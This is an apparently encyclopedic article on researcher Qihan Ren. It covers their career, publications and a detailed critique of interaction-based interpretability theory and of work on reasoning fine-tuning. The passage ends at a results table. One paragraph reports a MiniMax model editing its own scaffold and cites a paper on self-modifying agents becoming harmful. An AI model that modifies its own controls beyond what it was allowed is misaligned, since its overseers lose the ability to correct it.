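# Qihan Ren: research on neural network interpretability and the safety of AI agents

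## Who is Qihan Ren, and what path has their work taken?

Qihan Ren is a computer scientist who works on explaining neural networks and on the safety of AI agents. As of May 2026, they were a fourth-year doctoral student at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, under Quanshi Zhang, and an intern at MiniMax, a company in Shanghai that develops language models. Ren's earlier papers are about explaining a neural network's output through the joint effects of groups of inputs. Since 2025, most of their papers have been about how further training changes the way language models reason and what can go wrong when these models act with little supervision.

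A neural network takes an input with many parts, such as the patches of an image or the words of a sentence, and computes scores from it. An image classifier scores each possible label and outputs the one with the highest score. Training sets the millions of internal numbers that produce these scores, and nobody can read the reason for an answer directly from them. Interpretability, or explainable AI, is the field that tries to recover such reasons. One of its basic tools is masking, in which the researcher replaces an input variable with a neutral baseline value, so that the network cannot use it, and measures how much the score changes. If hiding either of two patches lowers the score for "cat" exactly as much as hiding both, then neither patch has an effect alone, and any method that assigns credit patch by patch will miss their joint effect. Zhang's group uses "interaction" to mean an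 effect that a set of inputs has only when all of them are present.

A language model is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time, scoring every possible next piece and picking one. An agent is a language model that uses tools over several steps, for example to search the web, run code and edit files. Its mistakes can therefore do damage before anyone reads its output.

### Education and posts

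Ren earned two bachelor's degrees through the joint institute of the University of Michigan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, one in computer science at Ann Arbor and one in electrical and computer engineering at Shanghai. They won China's National Scholarship in 2019 and 2020, ranking first of 244 both times, and Shanghai Jiao Tong named them an outstanding graduate in June 2022. Ren was a fourth-year doctoral student in spring 2026, which puts the start of the doctorate in autumn 2022, when Ren also began working as a teaching assistant at Shanghai Jiao Tong.

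Ren had been publishing with Zhang for about two years before becoming Zhang's doctoral student. The first item in *Qihan Ren*, Ren's page in the computer science bibliography dblp, is a 2020 preprint on neural networks for privacy protection, with Ren fifth of eight authors and Zhang last. Zhang's own short biography, *Quanshi Zhang*, lists the post of associate professor, a doctorate from the University of Tokyo in 2014, and subsequent postdoctoral work at the University of California, Los Angeles. Zhang leads a laboratory devoted to interpretability and theory-driven deep learning.

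From March 2025 to January 2026, Ren was a research intern at Shanghai AI Laboratory, where they worked on the reasoning and safety of language models and agents, mentored by Dongrui Liu. During the internship they contributed to SafeWork-R1, a reasoning model trained with safety as a goal, and AgentDoG, a model that judges whether an agent's actions are safe. In January 2026 they moved to MiniMax, where their stated focus is reinforcement learning for long coding tasks that span a whole repository (all the files that make up a program). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a reward based on how well it did, and shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward.

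The most recent record of Ren is from early June 2026, when their profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, listed their interests as explainable AI, the reasoning and safety of language models, and coding agents. Ren had added three papers in the previous few days, including the MiniMax report and version 1.5 of AgentDoG. It is unclear whether Ren has since finished the doctorate or left MiniMax.

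### The MiniMax report

*The MiniMax-M2 Series*, a technical report MiniMax released in May 2026, is the only public work from Ren's time at the company that carries Ren's name. It describes a family of models built for agent work. The main model has 229.9 billion parameters but uses only 9.8 billion of them for each token, which reduces the computation needed to run it.

The training for coding is the part closest to Ren's stated focus. The team gathered pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, from public GitHub repositories and kept those that the maintainers had accepted and that came with relevant tests. Agents then built a working software environment for each one, though this was less reliable outside Python because of clashing versions and dependencies. The tests supply the reward. For a bug fix, one set of tests fails before the human repair and passes after it, so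 it can be used to check whether the model's repair works. Another set passes both before and after the human repair, and is used to check whether the model has broken something else. For new features, the team used only the newly added tests, since these often call code that did not exist before. Because many pull requests never state the problem fully, a separate model compared each problem description with its tests and filled in missing information.

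The gains were uneven. M2.7 scored 39.8 on the coding benchmark NL2Repo, up from 26.6 for M2.5, an improvement MiniMax credits to new data from full repositories. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 46.8. M2.7 nearly matched GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, scoring 56.2 to GPT-5.4's 57.7. It trailed further on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, scoring 57.0 to GPT-5.4's 75.1.

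It is impossible to tell how much of this work Ren did, because the report lists more than 200 contributors alphabetically without giving their roles. Ren had been at the company for about four months when it came out. It is fair to conclude only that Ren worked on this kind of problem at MiniMax while the series was in development.

The same report describes what MiniMax calls an early form of self-evolution, in which M2.7 debugs failed training runs and edits its own scaffold, the program that manages its tools and memory. In three 24-hour runs across 22 machine learning competitions, it won medals in 66.6% of cases on average. Eight months earlier, Ren had co-written a paper on how agents that modify themselves can become harmful. Both works are on Ren's publication list, but nothing connects Ren to the self-evolution part of the M2 work.

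### The publication record

On machine learning papers, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last is often the supervisor. Some papers list several equal first authors, as Ren's often do. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the field's leading conferences, and T-PAMI and TMLR are journals.

| Year and venue | Paper | Ren's role |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, NeurIPS | *Interpreting Representation Quality of DNNs for 3D Point Cloud Processing* | Second of four authors |
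| 2022, ICLR (oral) | *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* | Equal first with Huiqi Deng |
| 2023, ICML | *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts* | Equal first with Deng |
| 2023, NeurIPS | *Towards the Difficulty for a Deep Neural Network to Learn Concepts of Different Complexities* | Fourth of six |
| 2024, ICLR | *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives in DNNs* | First author |
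| 2024, T-PAMI | *Rotation-Equivariant Quaternion Neural Networks for 3D Point Cloud Processing* | Third of seven |
| 2024, NeurIPS | *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* | Equal first with Junpeng Zhang |
| 2025, technical report | *SafeWork-R1* | Core contributor, responsible for efficient and safety-aware reasoning training |
| 2025 or 2026, TMLR | *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* | One of 15 equal first authors, in roughly alphabetical order |
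| 2026, ICLR | *Your Agent May Misevolve* | Equal first with Shuai Shao |
| 2026, ICLR | *Conditional Advantage Estimation for Reinforcement Learning in Large Reasoning Models* | Fifth of nine |
| 2026, ICLR | *Towards Self-Evolving Agent Benchmarks* | Fifth of eleven |
| 2026, technical report | *AgentDoG* | Core contributor |
| 2026, preprint | *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* | Equal first with Peng Wang |
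| 2026, technical report | *The MiniMax-M2 Series* | One of more than 200 contributors |

The ICLR 2024 paper, which proves conditions under which a few interactions are enough to describe a network, is the only one with Ren as sole first author. That makes it the most reliable single guide to what Ren can do independently, though it too builds on earlier work by Zhang's group.

Zhang co-authored every paper Ren published through 2024. Deng co-authored three of the conference papers from that period. Wen Shen, who received a doctorate from Tongji University in 2022 and then joined Shanghai Jiao Tong as a postdoctoral researcher, co-authored the two papers on 3D point clouds (sets of points that describe a shape in space) and the 2024 proof. From 2025, Ren published with a different group. Liu, Shuai Shao and Jing Shao all co-authored the misevolution paper and the one on agent benchmarks.

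Ren kept working with earlier co-authors after changing subject. Liu had been a co-author since the 2021 point cloud paper, was joint first author of the NeurIPS 2023 paper and also appears on the NeurIPS 2024 one. Ren had therefore published with Liu for more than three years before going to work under them at Shanghai AI Laboratory. The older collaboration also continued. The 2026 preprint on supervised fine-tuning, the further training of a model on example answers that it learns to imitate, has Zhang, Liu and both Shaos among its authors.

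Public listings of Ren's publications differ slightly. Ren dates the survey of self-evolving agents to 2025, while ML Anthology's page *Ren, Qihan* lists it under TMLR 2026 with a longer subtitle. The preprint had been out since July 2025, so the difference in dates doesn't affect who had the ideas first. In January 2026 Ren announced four acceptances at ICLR, but lists only three papers under that conference.

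One author database, in its entry *Qihan Ren*, lists at least 22 papers from 2020 to 2025, but three are preprints of papers it also lists in published form, which leaves 19. Four of the 19 are missing from Ren's own list: the 2020 preprint on privacy protection, an article on interactions and learning dynamics, a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, and a preprint on colouring images automatically. The article on interactions is clearly part of the work of Zhang's group. The colouring preprint is very different from Ren's other papers, and a database that matches authors by name could have included someone else's paper by mistake.

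### Two other researchers named Ren

Qibing Ren is easy to mistake for Qihan Ren because their careers are so similar. On a personal page, *Qibing Ren「任麒冰」*, Qibing Ren describes themselves as a doctoral candidate at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who works on AI safety and has spent time at MiniMax and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Both are in a selective programme at the university named after the mathematician Wu Wenjun. Qibing Ren has also co-written a paper that uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, and Qihan Ren's early tools also come from game theory.

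Qibing Ren has a different supervisor, Lizhuang Ma, and works on different subjects within safety: attacks that get language models to produce harmful answers, and collusion among groups of agents. The best known of those papers, *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, won an outstanding paper award from the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2025. The association's listing, *Qibing Ren*, includes Dongrui Liu and Jing Shao among its authors, so shared co-authors don't distinguish the two researchers. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* lists both Qihan Ren and Qibing Ren, as well as a Qibin Ren, so a citation to "Q. Ren" on agent safety has to be checked against the full name.

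In the interpretability papers, Qihan Ren can be confused with Jie Ren, who was also a doctoral student of Zhang's. Jie Ren is the first-listed author of *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, as *Jie Ren (任洁)* shows. That paper appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023, the same year Qihan Ren's proof first came out as a preprint with "the emergence of sparse symbolic concepts" in its title. Both are "Ren et al. (2023)" in a reference list, but Jie Ren's paper defines and measures the sparse concepts, while Qihan Ren's examines the conditions under which they must appear. dblp lists both researchers as co-authors of the 2021 preprint on the representation bottleneck, but does not list Jie Ren on the version published at ICLR.

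### Talks and public statements

Ren's talks have mostly been about interpretability. In March and April 2022, Ren and Deng presented the representation bottleneck paper to two online audiences in China. In September 2024, Ren spoke about the theory of symbolic concepts in neural networks at a national forum for doctoral students at Peking University. A month later, Ren and Zhang gave a remote talk at Carnegie Mellon University. Ren then spoke at five American universities in November and December: UCLA, UC Berkeley, the University of Southern California, Johns Hopkins and the University of Pennsylvania.

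The Carnegie Mellon talk and the American tour had the same title, *Can inference logic of a neural network be faithfully explained as symbolic concepts?* The "symbolic concepts" are interactions. Faithfulness is a hard standard to meet because an explanation can look sensible to a person and still misdescribe what the network computes. Ren has co-written a chapter of a Chinese textbook on explainable AI, and several of the papers have companion posts on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site.

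No interview, essay or post has turned up in which Ren takes a position on AI governance or long-term risk from AI. They list "frontier risks of LLMs and agents" among their research topics, and the survey of self-evolving agents has "Artificial Super Intelligence" in its subtitle. But the survey has 27 authors, so its subtitle is weak evidence of what any one of them expects.

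## Can a network's output be explained by a few combinations of inputs?

Ren's interpretability papers depend on a claim that Zhang's group has developed over several years. The claim is that a trained network's score for an input can be explained by a few interactions, and that the network uses these interactions to reach its answer. The evidence that a few interactions are enough is fairly good, at least for only about ten input variables, but the evidence that the network uses them is much weaker.

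### Defining an interaction

Take an input with n variables and a network that gives it a single score. For a classifier, Zhang's group usually takes the log odds of the correct label, which rise as the network becomes more confident in it. Write u(T) for the score when only the variables in T are unmasked, minus the score when everything is masked. The interaction effect of a set S is then

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · u(T), summed over every subset T of S,

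where |S| is the number of variables in S, also called the order of the interaction. The formula comes from game theory. John Harsanyi introduced it in 1963, and it gives what a coalition of players earns beyond what its smaller groups already account for.

Suppose two words each raise the score by 1 on their own and by 5 together. Each word has an effect of 1, and the pair has an additional effect of 5 − 1 − 1 = 3. Adding the effects of whatever is unmasked reproduces every output: 0 with both words masked, 1 with only one word present, and 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 with both present.

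The same sum works for any number of variables, because the alternating signs cancel everything except the output being reconstructed. This property, called universal matching, holds for any function. There are 2^n ways to mask n variables, and the formula turns those 2^n outputs into 2^n effects. It would reproduce an untrained network or a table of random numbers just as exactly. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, raised this worry about their own group's method, allowing that I(S) might be "just a mathematical transformation". The empirical claim therefore has to rest on sparsity. We learn something about the network if a few dozen effects out of a thousand reproduce nearly all the outputs.

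### The sparsity theorem

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, tried to explain why sparsity appears. Their theorem has three premises:

- No interaction involves more than M variables, where M is less than n. The team's reasoning is that a pattern that fails when any one of 100 patches disappears is probably overfitted, and networks don't commonly learn such things.
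- Average confidence rises as less of the input is masked. For each number m, average u over every way of leaving m variables unmasked. This average, ū(m), must never fall as m grows. A single extra word can still mislead the network, since only the average matters.
- Average confidence doesn't collapse under masking. For any m′ smaller than m, ū(m′) must be at least (m′/m)^p times ū(m), for some constant p. With p = 1, masking half the variables costs at most half the average score. With p = 2 it can cost three quarters.

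The proof uses A(k), the sum of all order-k effects. A given set of k variables falls inside a random choice of m variables with a known probability, so ū(m) is a weighted sum of A(1) up to A(M). The two premises about confidence keep ū(m) between zero and m^p · ū(1). This polynomial bound on the averages restricts the sums, and each A(k) has a size of about n^(p+δ) · ū(1). The correction δ depends on how the sums of different orders combine, and the theorem sets no fixed upper bound on it.

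An interaction is salient if the size of its effect is at least τ. Let η(k) be the share of order-k effects that remains after positive and negative ones cancel. There are then at most |A(k)| / (τ · |η(k)|) salient order-k interactions. This bound grows like n^(p+δ) / (τ · |η(k)|), which is polynomial in n, while the number of possible interactions doubles with every added variable.

The argument's weak point is that positive and negative effects can cancel. For example, ten effects of +1 and nine of −1 sum to 1 but have a total size of 19, so η is 1/19. With τ = 1, the bound is 19, which is just the true count. In general, A(k)/η(k) equals the total size of the order-k effects, so the last step of the proof only divides this total by τ to limit how many effects can have size τ or more. The premises limit A(k) but not cancellation. Ren and colleagues accept that the bound becomes much higher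 when effects nearly cancel, though they note that it stays well below the number of possible interactions unless η is exponentially small. They also write that the theory guarantees sparsity without computing the interactions. That seems too strong, since η can't be known without computing them.

### The test on language models

The team tested the theorem on the language models OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B. They used 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and had each model predict the next word. In each sentence they chose ten meaningful words as the variables, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 possible interactions. They counted an interaction as salient if its effect was larger than 5% of the largest one.

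| Model | Sentences where average confidence rises throughout | Average salient interactions | Average bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.87% | 28.7 | 197.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.52% | 50.5 | 293.2 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.46% | 30.1 | 184.2 |

The measured p was around 0.9 to 1.5, so these models lose confidence fairly gradually as words are removed. Only 3% to 5% of the possible interactions were salient, far fewer than the 18% to 29% that the theorem's bound allows.

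Sentences that broke the rising-confidence premise were also fairly sparse, with averages of 43 to 80 salient interactions. The theorem doesn't apply to them, so something else must be keeping their counts low. The premise about order also added little in this test, because the team set M = 9 with ten variables, which rules out only the interaction among all ten words.

Some of the sparsity also comes from how the team prepared the data. They dropped sentences on which a model had low confidence or predicted a word like "the". Before counting, they also removed small "noise" terms from the outputs, up to 4% of the full change in score, and chose those terms to make the effects as sparse as possible. Removing noise matters because an order-10 effect adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so independent noise in each output produces 1,024 times the variance in the effect. However, the counts then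 describe a cleaned-up version of each model's output.

### Functions with no sparse description

The paper describes cases where sparsity fails, and the clearest is parity. Let u be +1 when the number of unmasked variables is odd and −1 when it is even, with u = 0 when everything is masked. A single variable has an effect of 1. For a pair, subtracting the two single-variable effects from the output of −1 gives an effect of −1 − 1 − 1 = −3. For a set of three, the smaller sets inside it contribute three effects of 1 and three of −3, which total −6, so the triple's effect must be 7 to bring the output to +1. The effects roughly double in size with each added variable, and none is zero.

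The team also trained a small network to judge whether a string of ten binary digits contains an odd number of ones. It reached 100% accuracy on its 1,000 training strings, and its p was between 9.9 and 19.7, far above the values for the language models. Ren and colleagues argue, fairly, that this isn't a typical classification task. But counting the ones and checking whether the total is odd is a simple, symbolic rule, and it has no sparse description in terms of interactions, so a rule can be simple without its interactions being sparse.

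The formula also produces many effects when any one of several inputs is enough. Suppose a network recognises sky whenever at least one of ten blue patches is visible. Every non-empty set of patches then has u = 1, and the formula returns 1,023 effects of +1 or −1 for this one rule. Zhang's group therefore adds OR interactions, which contribute their effect when any variable in the set is present. They split each output into a part that AND interactions explain and a part that OR interactions explain, and the sky rule becomes a single OR effect.

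The drawback is that many splits now fit the outputs equally well, because there are about twice as many effects as outputs. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, choose the split that minimises the total size of the effects, a standard way to push small ones towards zero. How sparse a network looks depends partly on the extraction method. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, found that their own method gave sparser interactions than the original formula did on the same networks.

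### From sparse effects to "symbolic concepts"

Even granting sparsity, it takes several more steps to conclude that a network encodes these interactions as concepts.

The effects depend on the baseline, the value that replaces a masked input. Suppose a network multiplies two inputs with values 3 and 2. If the baseline is 0, neither input has an effect alone and the pair has an effect of 6. If the baseline is 1, the first input has an effect of 2, the second has an effect of 1, and the pair has an effect of 2. Li and Zhang used each variable's average value for tables and photographs, zero for handwritten digits, and the centre of the object for point clouds. These are sensible choices, but they don't follow from the network itself.

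The interactions also depend on which variables the researcher picks. In the SQuAD test, at least twenty words of each sentence stayed visible, so an effect credited to one word may belong to that word together with its unmasked neighbours. Testing every combination of masked words isn't practical, since a 30-word sentence would need more than a billion runs. In reply to this kind of objection, Ren and colleagues enlarged the image regions in handwritten digits from 3×3 to 7×7 pixels and found that the effects stayed sparse. This is evidence that sparsity doesn't depend on one particular way of dividing the input, but it doesn't show that any one division gives the real interactions.

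In the parity example with ten variables, the largest effect has a size of 1,023, so the 5% threshold keeps 386 interactions and discards 637 as noise, although every one of them is exact. The team defends the threshold by arguing that an effect built from so many outputs will usually be either exactly zero or sizeable, because a tiny remainder would require an unlikely coincidence. Yet they also describe the effects below the threshold as shrinking roughly exponentially, which sounds more like a gradual decline than a clear gap between sizeable effects and zero.

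The most serious objection is that interactions are computed from a network's outputs alone, so they don't show how the network reached those outputs. Two networks that give the same outputs under every masking have the same interactions, even if one computes the answer step by step and the other looks it up in a table. The 2024 dynamics paper makes nearly this point against rival methods, observing that a simpler model can match a network's outputs without using the same inference patterns. It also accepts that no neuron need explicitly represent an AND interaction, and claims only that the function as a whole "equivalently" encodes one. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024), which uses the same kind of explanation, goes further and treats universal matching as a theoretical guarantee of faithfulness. Universal matching can't guarantee this because, as already noted,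 it holds for any function.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study a network's internal parts, often use a stricter definition of "faithful". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines an explanation as faithful to the extent that it predicts the network's intermediate activations, layer by layer. A list of interactions doesn't predict those activations. It could still be a good and useful summary of the network's behaviour under masking, but that is less than the "inference logic" described in the titles and abstracts.

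### Transfer between inputs and between models

The group's main reply is that a mathematical trick wouldn't repeatedly produce the same interactions. Li and Zhang proposed that real concepts should be sparse, recur across inputs of the same category and across networks trained for the same task, and consistently favour one label. They reported 20 to 80 salient interactions per input and found that the networks they trained generally met these criteria, apart from a few extreme cases.

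Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, measured how often the same interactions recur across inputs. For a network that detects eyeglasses in photographs, they divided each of 50 faces into nine parts and listed the 100 most frequent salient interactions. That list covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in an average face. A similar list for 3D models of motorbikes covered 68.7%. Nine parts allow about a thousand AND and OR interactions, so a random list of 100 would cover about a tenth of the salient ones. Both lists covered far more, which counts against the idea that the interactions are arbitrary.

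The overlap between language models is smaller. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, gave pairs of models the same prompt and compared how they predicted the same next word. Each pair had 2 to 22 shared interactions per prediction and 58 to 78 unshared ones. The shared interactions were stronger, and among the more capable models they accounted for 61% to 77% of the score. That percentage somewhat overstates their importance because it compares net contributions, so large unshared effects that cancel each other barely affect it. Lou and colleagues interpret these canceling effects as noise. They did not test closed frontier models, and they looked only at single next-word predictions, so the result may not apply to long chains of reasoning.

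Transfer makes it more likely that interactions capture regularities in the task. It can't settle the question about internal computation, because two models that respond similarly to masking will share interactions even if they work differently inside. Chen and colleagues, from the same group, also named the interactions' lack of generalisation power as an obstacle to the claim. Ren's other papers examine which interactions generalise to new data.

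### The 2026 revision and outside criticism

The 2026 paper also revises the theory. It drops the cap on order and the polynomial premise, and assumes only that average confidence rises as variables are unmasked, without sudden changes in the gain from one more variable. To address cancellation, the paper measures it. More than a tenth of the total effect survived cancellation in over 96.6% of samples on language models and over 86.9% on image networks. But the new estimate of the number of interactions comes from drawing 10,000 random confidence curves for each setting and reporting the 95th percentile, so it describes typical cases without guaranteeing anything about a particular network.

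Its experiments are the best evidence for sparsity so far. They cover image networks, a point cloud network and language models of up to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5, Phi-4 and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. The average number of salient interactions ranged from 10.2 to 79.1, and model size made little difference. Using only the 100 strongest interactions for each input, the team reproduced the outputs under all maskings with an R² of 0.997 (1 would be a perfect fit). The sparsity is mostly real. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their fitting method favours sparse answers, but no method could fit about a thousand unrelated outputs this accurately with 100 numbers.

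Criticism from outside the group has focused on practicality. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) object that AND interactions can amplify small variations in the output, and prefer a Fourier transform, which keeps them small. Their method handles around 1,000 input variables, whereas Zhang's group usually works with ten. Parity, which takes many AND interactions to describe, is a single term in a Fourier description. Both descriptions reproduce the same outputs, so which patterns look "primitive" depends on the description one chooses. A survey, *Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), is more favourable, calling the theory "a compelling perspective", but it summarises the group's findings without testing them.

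The claims in Ren's papers are more cautious in the closing pages than in the abstracts. The ICLR paper says it is "still hard to say" that interactions are the ultimate explanation of a network, and lists distinguishing memorisation from logical reasoning among the unsolved problems. The 2026 paper goes further, stating that AND and OR interactions are one possible representation among others and are not fully equivalent to the function the network computes.

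## Which patterns do networks learn, and when do they carry over to new data?

Two networks that do equally well on their training data can do very differently on new data. Zhang's group has tried to explain this by the complexity of a network's interactions, arguing that simple interactions tend to carry over to new inputs and complex ones don't. Ren has worked on the idea since 2021. The papers use "order" for two different measures of complexity, so some of their results seem contradictory but aren't.

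### The representation bottleneck

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, studied pairs of input variables. Take two image patches, i and j, and a context S, meaning a set of other patches that stay unmasked. If v is the network's score, the joint effect of the pair in that context is

Δv(i, j, S) = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S).

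The multi-order interaction I^(m)(i, j) is the average of this effect over all contexts of exactly m other variables, where m is the order. At order 0, only the two patches are visible, and at the highest order, all the other patches are visible too.

The team averaged the absolute value of I^(m) over pairs and inputs and found a U-shaped curve. The pairs' joint effects were strong when m was below about a tenth or above about nine tenths of the variables, and weak when m was near half. They called this the representation bottleneck and found it in several image classifiers and in small networks trained on tables of 10 or 12 variables.

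Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, found the same curve in vision transformers, point cloud networks and language classifiers such as BERT. They also gave a more intuitive explanation, based on the number of contexts, C(n−2, m). With n = 12 variables, there is 1 context at m = 0, 252 at m = 5, and 1 at m = 10. In training, each context pushes the network's parameters in some direction, and the average of these pushes shapes I^(m). If the directions are unrelated, the average of 252 pushes is about 16 times weaker (the square root of 252) than a single context's push, so the network learns little at that order.

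In the full formula, the strength of learning is proportional to (n − m − 1)/√C(n−2, m). For n = 12, this gives 11, 0.38 and 1 at orders 0, 5 and 10, so the predicted U is higher at the low-order end. For an image of 256 patches, the formula makes learning at middle orders more than 10^37 times weaker than at m = 0. To match the measured curves, Deng and colleagues replace n with a much smaller number, arguing that networks learn redundant features. That is plausible, but it gives the theory an adjustable parameter. The formula also treats the pushes from different contexts as uncorrelated, although two contexts that share most of their patches probably push in similar directions.

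I have a more basic doubt about the measure — put impersonally, I^(m) averages over contexts before the absolute value is taken.

A pair whose effect is +1 in half of the contexts and −1 in the other half therefore scores zero. Even a table of random numbers would produce a U-shaped curve, since its joint effects would largely cancel when averaged over 252 contexts but couldn't cancel when there is only one. Deng and colleagues conclude that networks extract little from half-visible images, but the curve would look the same if a network used such images heavily in ways that varied between contexts. Taking the absolute value of the effect in each context before averaging would distinguish these two cases.

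### Fitting the training data and generalising from it

The team also added terms to the training objective that encourage or penalise a chosen range of orders. They trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. The normal network had a training loss of 0.004 and a gap of 0.580 between its training and test losses. The version pushed towards high orders had the same training loss and a larger gap of 0.761, while the version pushed towards low orders had a higher training loss of 0.093 and a smaller gap of 0.384. Deng and colleagues conclude that low-order networks generalise better but fit the training data less well.

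Here, "generalise better" means only having a smaller gap between training and test performance. A network can narrow that gap by fitting its training data less closely, without getting more new cases right. In the 2021 experiments, the low-order AlexNet classified 86.97% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and the high-order one 88.68%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, the low-order version did better, with 58.68% against 56.12%. Networks pushed towards the middle orders did about as well as the others, so the bottleneck doesn't seem to matter much for accuracy.

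It matters more for adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand small input changes designed to fool a network. On census data, an eight-layer network pushed towards low orders was 44.65% accurate under attack, compared with 39.33% for the normal network and 2.02% for one pushed towards high orders.

### Why the two meanings of "order" don't conflict

The sparsity theorem assumes that interactions among very many variables vanish, while the bottleneck papers report strong effects at high orders. These are compatible because "order" means the number of interacting variables in the theorem, but the number of visible variables around a pair in the bottleneck papers.

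Suppose an input has 12 variables and only two interactions: one of +1 between i and j, and one of −2 among i, j and a third variable k. When none of the other ten variables are visible, the joint effect of i and j is 1. When five are visible, k is among them half the time, so the average effect is 0. When all ten are visible, the effect is 1 − 2 = −1. The strengths (absolute values) are 1, 0 and 1, a U-shaped curve, even though no interaction involves more than three variables.

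The rest of Ren's interpretability work on generalisation draws on the theorem. The ICML 2023 paper with Deng concerns Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. Ren, Deng and their co-authors proved that random noise in the inputs or weights disturbs high-order interactions more than low-order ones, and argued that Bayesian networks therefore tend to avoid complex interactions.

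### Learning in two phases

In *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a team led by Junpeng Zhang tracked interactions during the training of image, text and point cloud classifiers. Before training, most of the interaction strength was at middle orders. Random effects would produce this pattern, because ten variables form 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one. In the first phase of training, the middle and high orders faded and low-order interactions grew. In the second phase, the network added interactions of steadily higher order.

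The team marked the start of the second phase as the point when the gap between training and test loss began to widen, which they read as the start of overfitting. The match between the second phase and overfitting is therefore partly a result of how they defined the phases, but they also found that most networks had almost only low-order interactions at that point. Test accuracy kept rising in the second phase, so "overfitting" here doesn't mean that the network was getting worse at its task.

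Two further experiments support the link between high-order interactions and poor generalisation. In the first, the average interactions in training and test images became less similar as the order rose, though noise in the high-order estimates could cause some of that. In the second, which is more convincing, Zhang and colleagues gave 0.17% of the training examples wrong labels, which a network can only memorise. The network used much higher-order interactions for those examples than for correctly labelled ones.

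Ren and colleagues then set out to prove the pattern in their NeurIPS 2024 paper. The derivation has three steps:

- They use universal matching to write the network's output as a sum of interaction effects, which serve as weights.
- They treat learning as a regression that tries to recover the weights of the fully trained network.
- They add noise to the regression and treat training as a gradual fall in that noise.

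If each output has independent noise of variance σ², an order-k effect has noise of variance 2^k · σ². The variance is 4σ² for a pair and 64σ² for a set of six, which is 16 times as much. In the regression, this noise acts as a penalty of 2^k · σ² times the squared weight, so large sets are harder to learn.

A simplified case with a single interaction shows why simple interactions appear before complex ones as the noise, σ², falls. A set of k variables is fully visible in only one of 2^k maskings, so leaving out its interaction causes little error, while the penalty on that interaction grows with k. The best weight is the final weight divided by 1 + 4^k · σ². At σ² = 0.01, a pair reaches 86% of its final weight and a set of six reaches 2%. At σ² = 0.0001, the pair is almost complete and the set of six has reached 71%.

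The general claim, Proposition 1, is that the advantage of lower orders over higher ones shrinks steadily as σ² falls. Ren and colleagues prove several supporting results but not this one, which they check numerically for different numbers of variables. The abstract's claim to prove the two-phase dynamics is therefore too strong, especially since the paper explains the first phase only in words, as the removal of random initial interactions.

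The penalty also depends on the team's simplifying assumption that the noise doesn't depend on the interaction's weight. Their lemma instead divides the noise by that weight. If that is the weight being learned, it cancels in the regression, and the noise adds the same constant whatever the network learns. The preference for low orders appears only under the simplifying assumption.

The theoretical distributions matched the measured ones well in the second phase. But the team took the final interactions from the trained network and chose σ² at each stage to give the best match. The theory therefore describes how the network reaches its final interactions but can't predict what they will be. The match is still evidence that networks learn simple interactions first, because one adjustable number per stage had to fit a whole distribution. It is weaker evidence that falling noise is the cause,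 since other penalties that grow with order might fit too. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know exactly how σ² relates to training.

They suggest watching for a rise in high-order interactions to decide when to stop training on particular examples, but don't test this. A 2025 preprint from the group, *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, continues the attempt to explain generalisation through individual interactions.

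### Training language models on worked reasoning

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures performance directly instead of analysing interactions. It responds to a common view that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes language models memorise, while reinforcement learning helps them generalise. Ren, Wang and colleagues argue that whether a model generalises after SFT depends on how long the training lasts, what data it uses and how capable the model was beforehand.

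Their main dataset has 20,480 maths problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote long reasoning for each one, and the team kept only solutions with correct final answers. They trained base models, which have had no instruction tuning, for eight passes through the data, or 640 steps. They tested the trained models on maths and on subjects absent from the training data. The scores below are percentages averaged over three runs with Qwen3-14B.

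| Training step | AIME24 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (coding) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 |
| 20 | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 |
| 80 | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 |
| 640 | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 |

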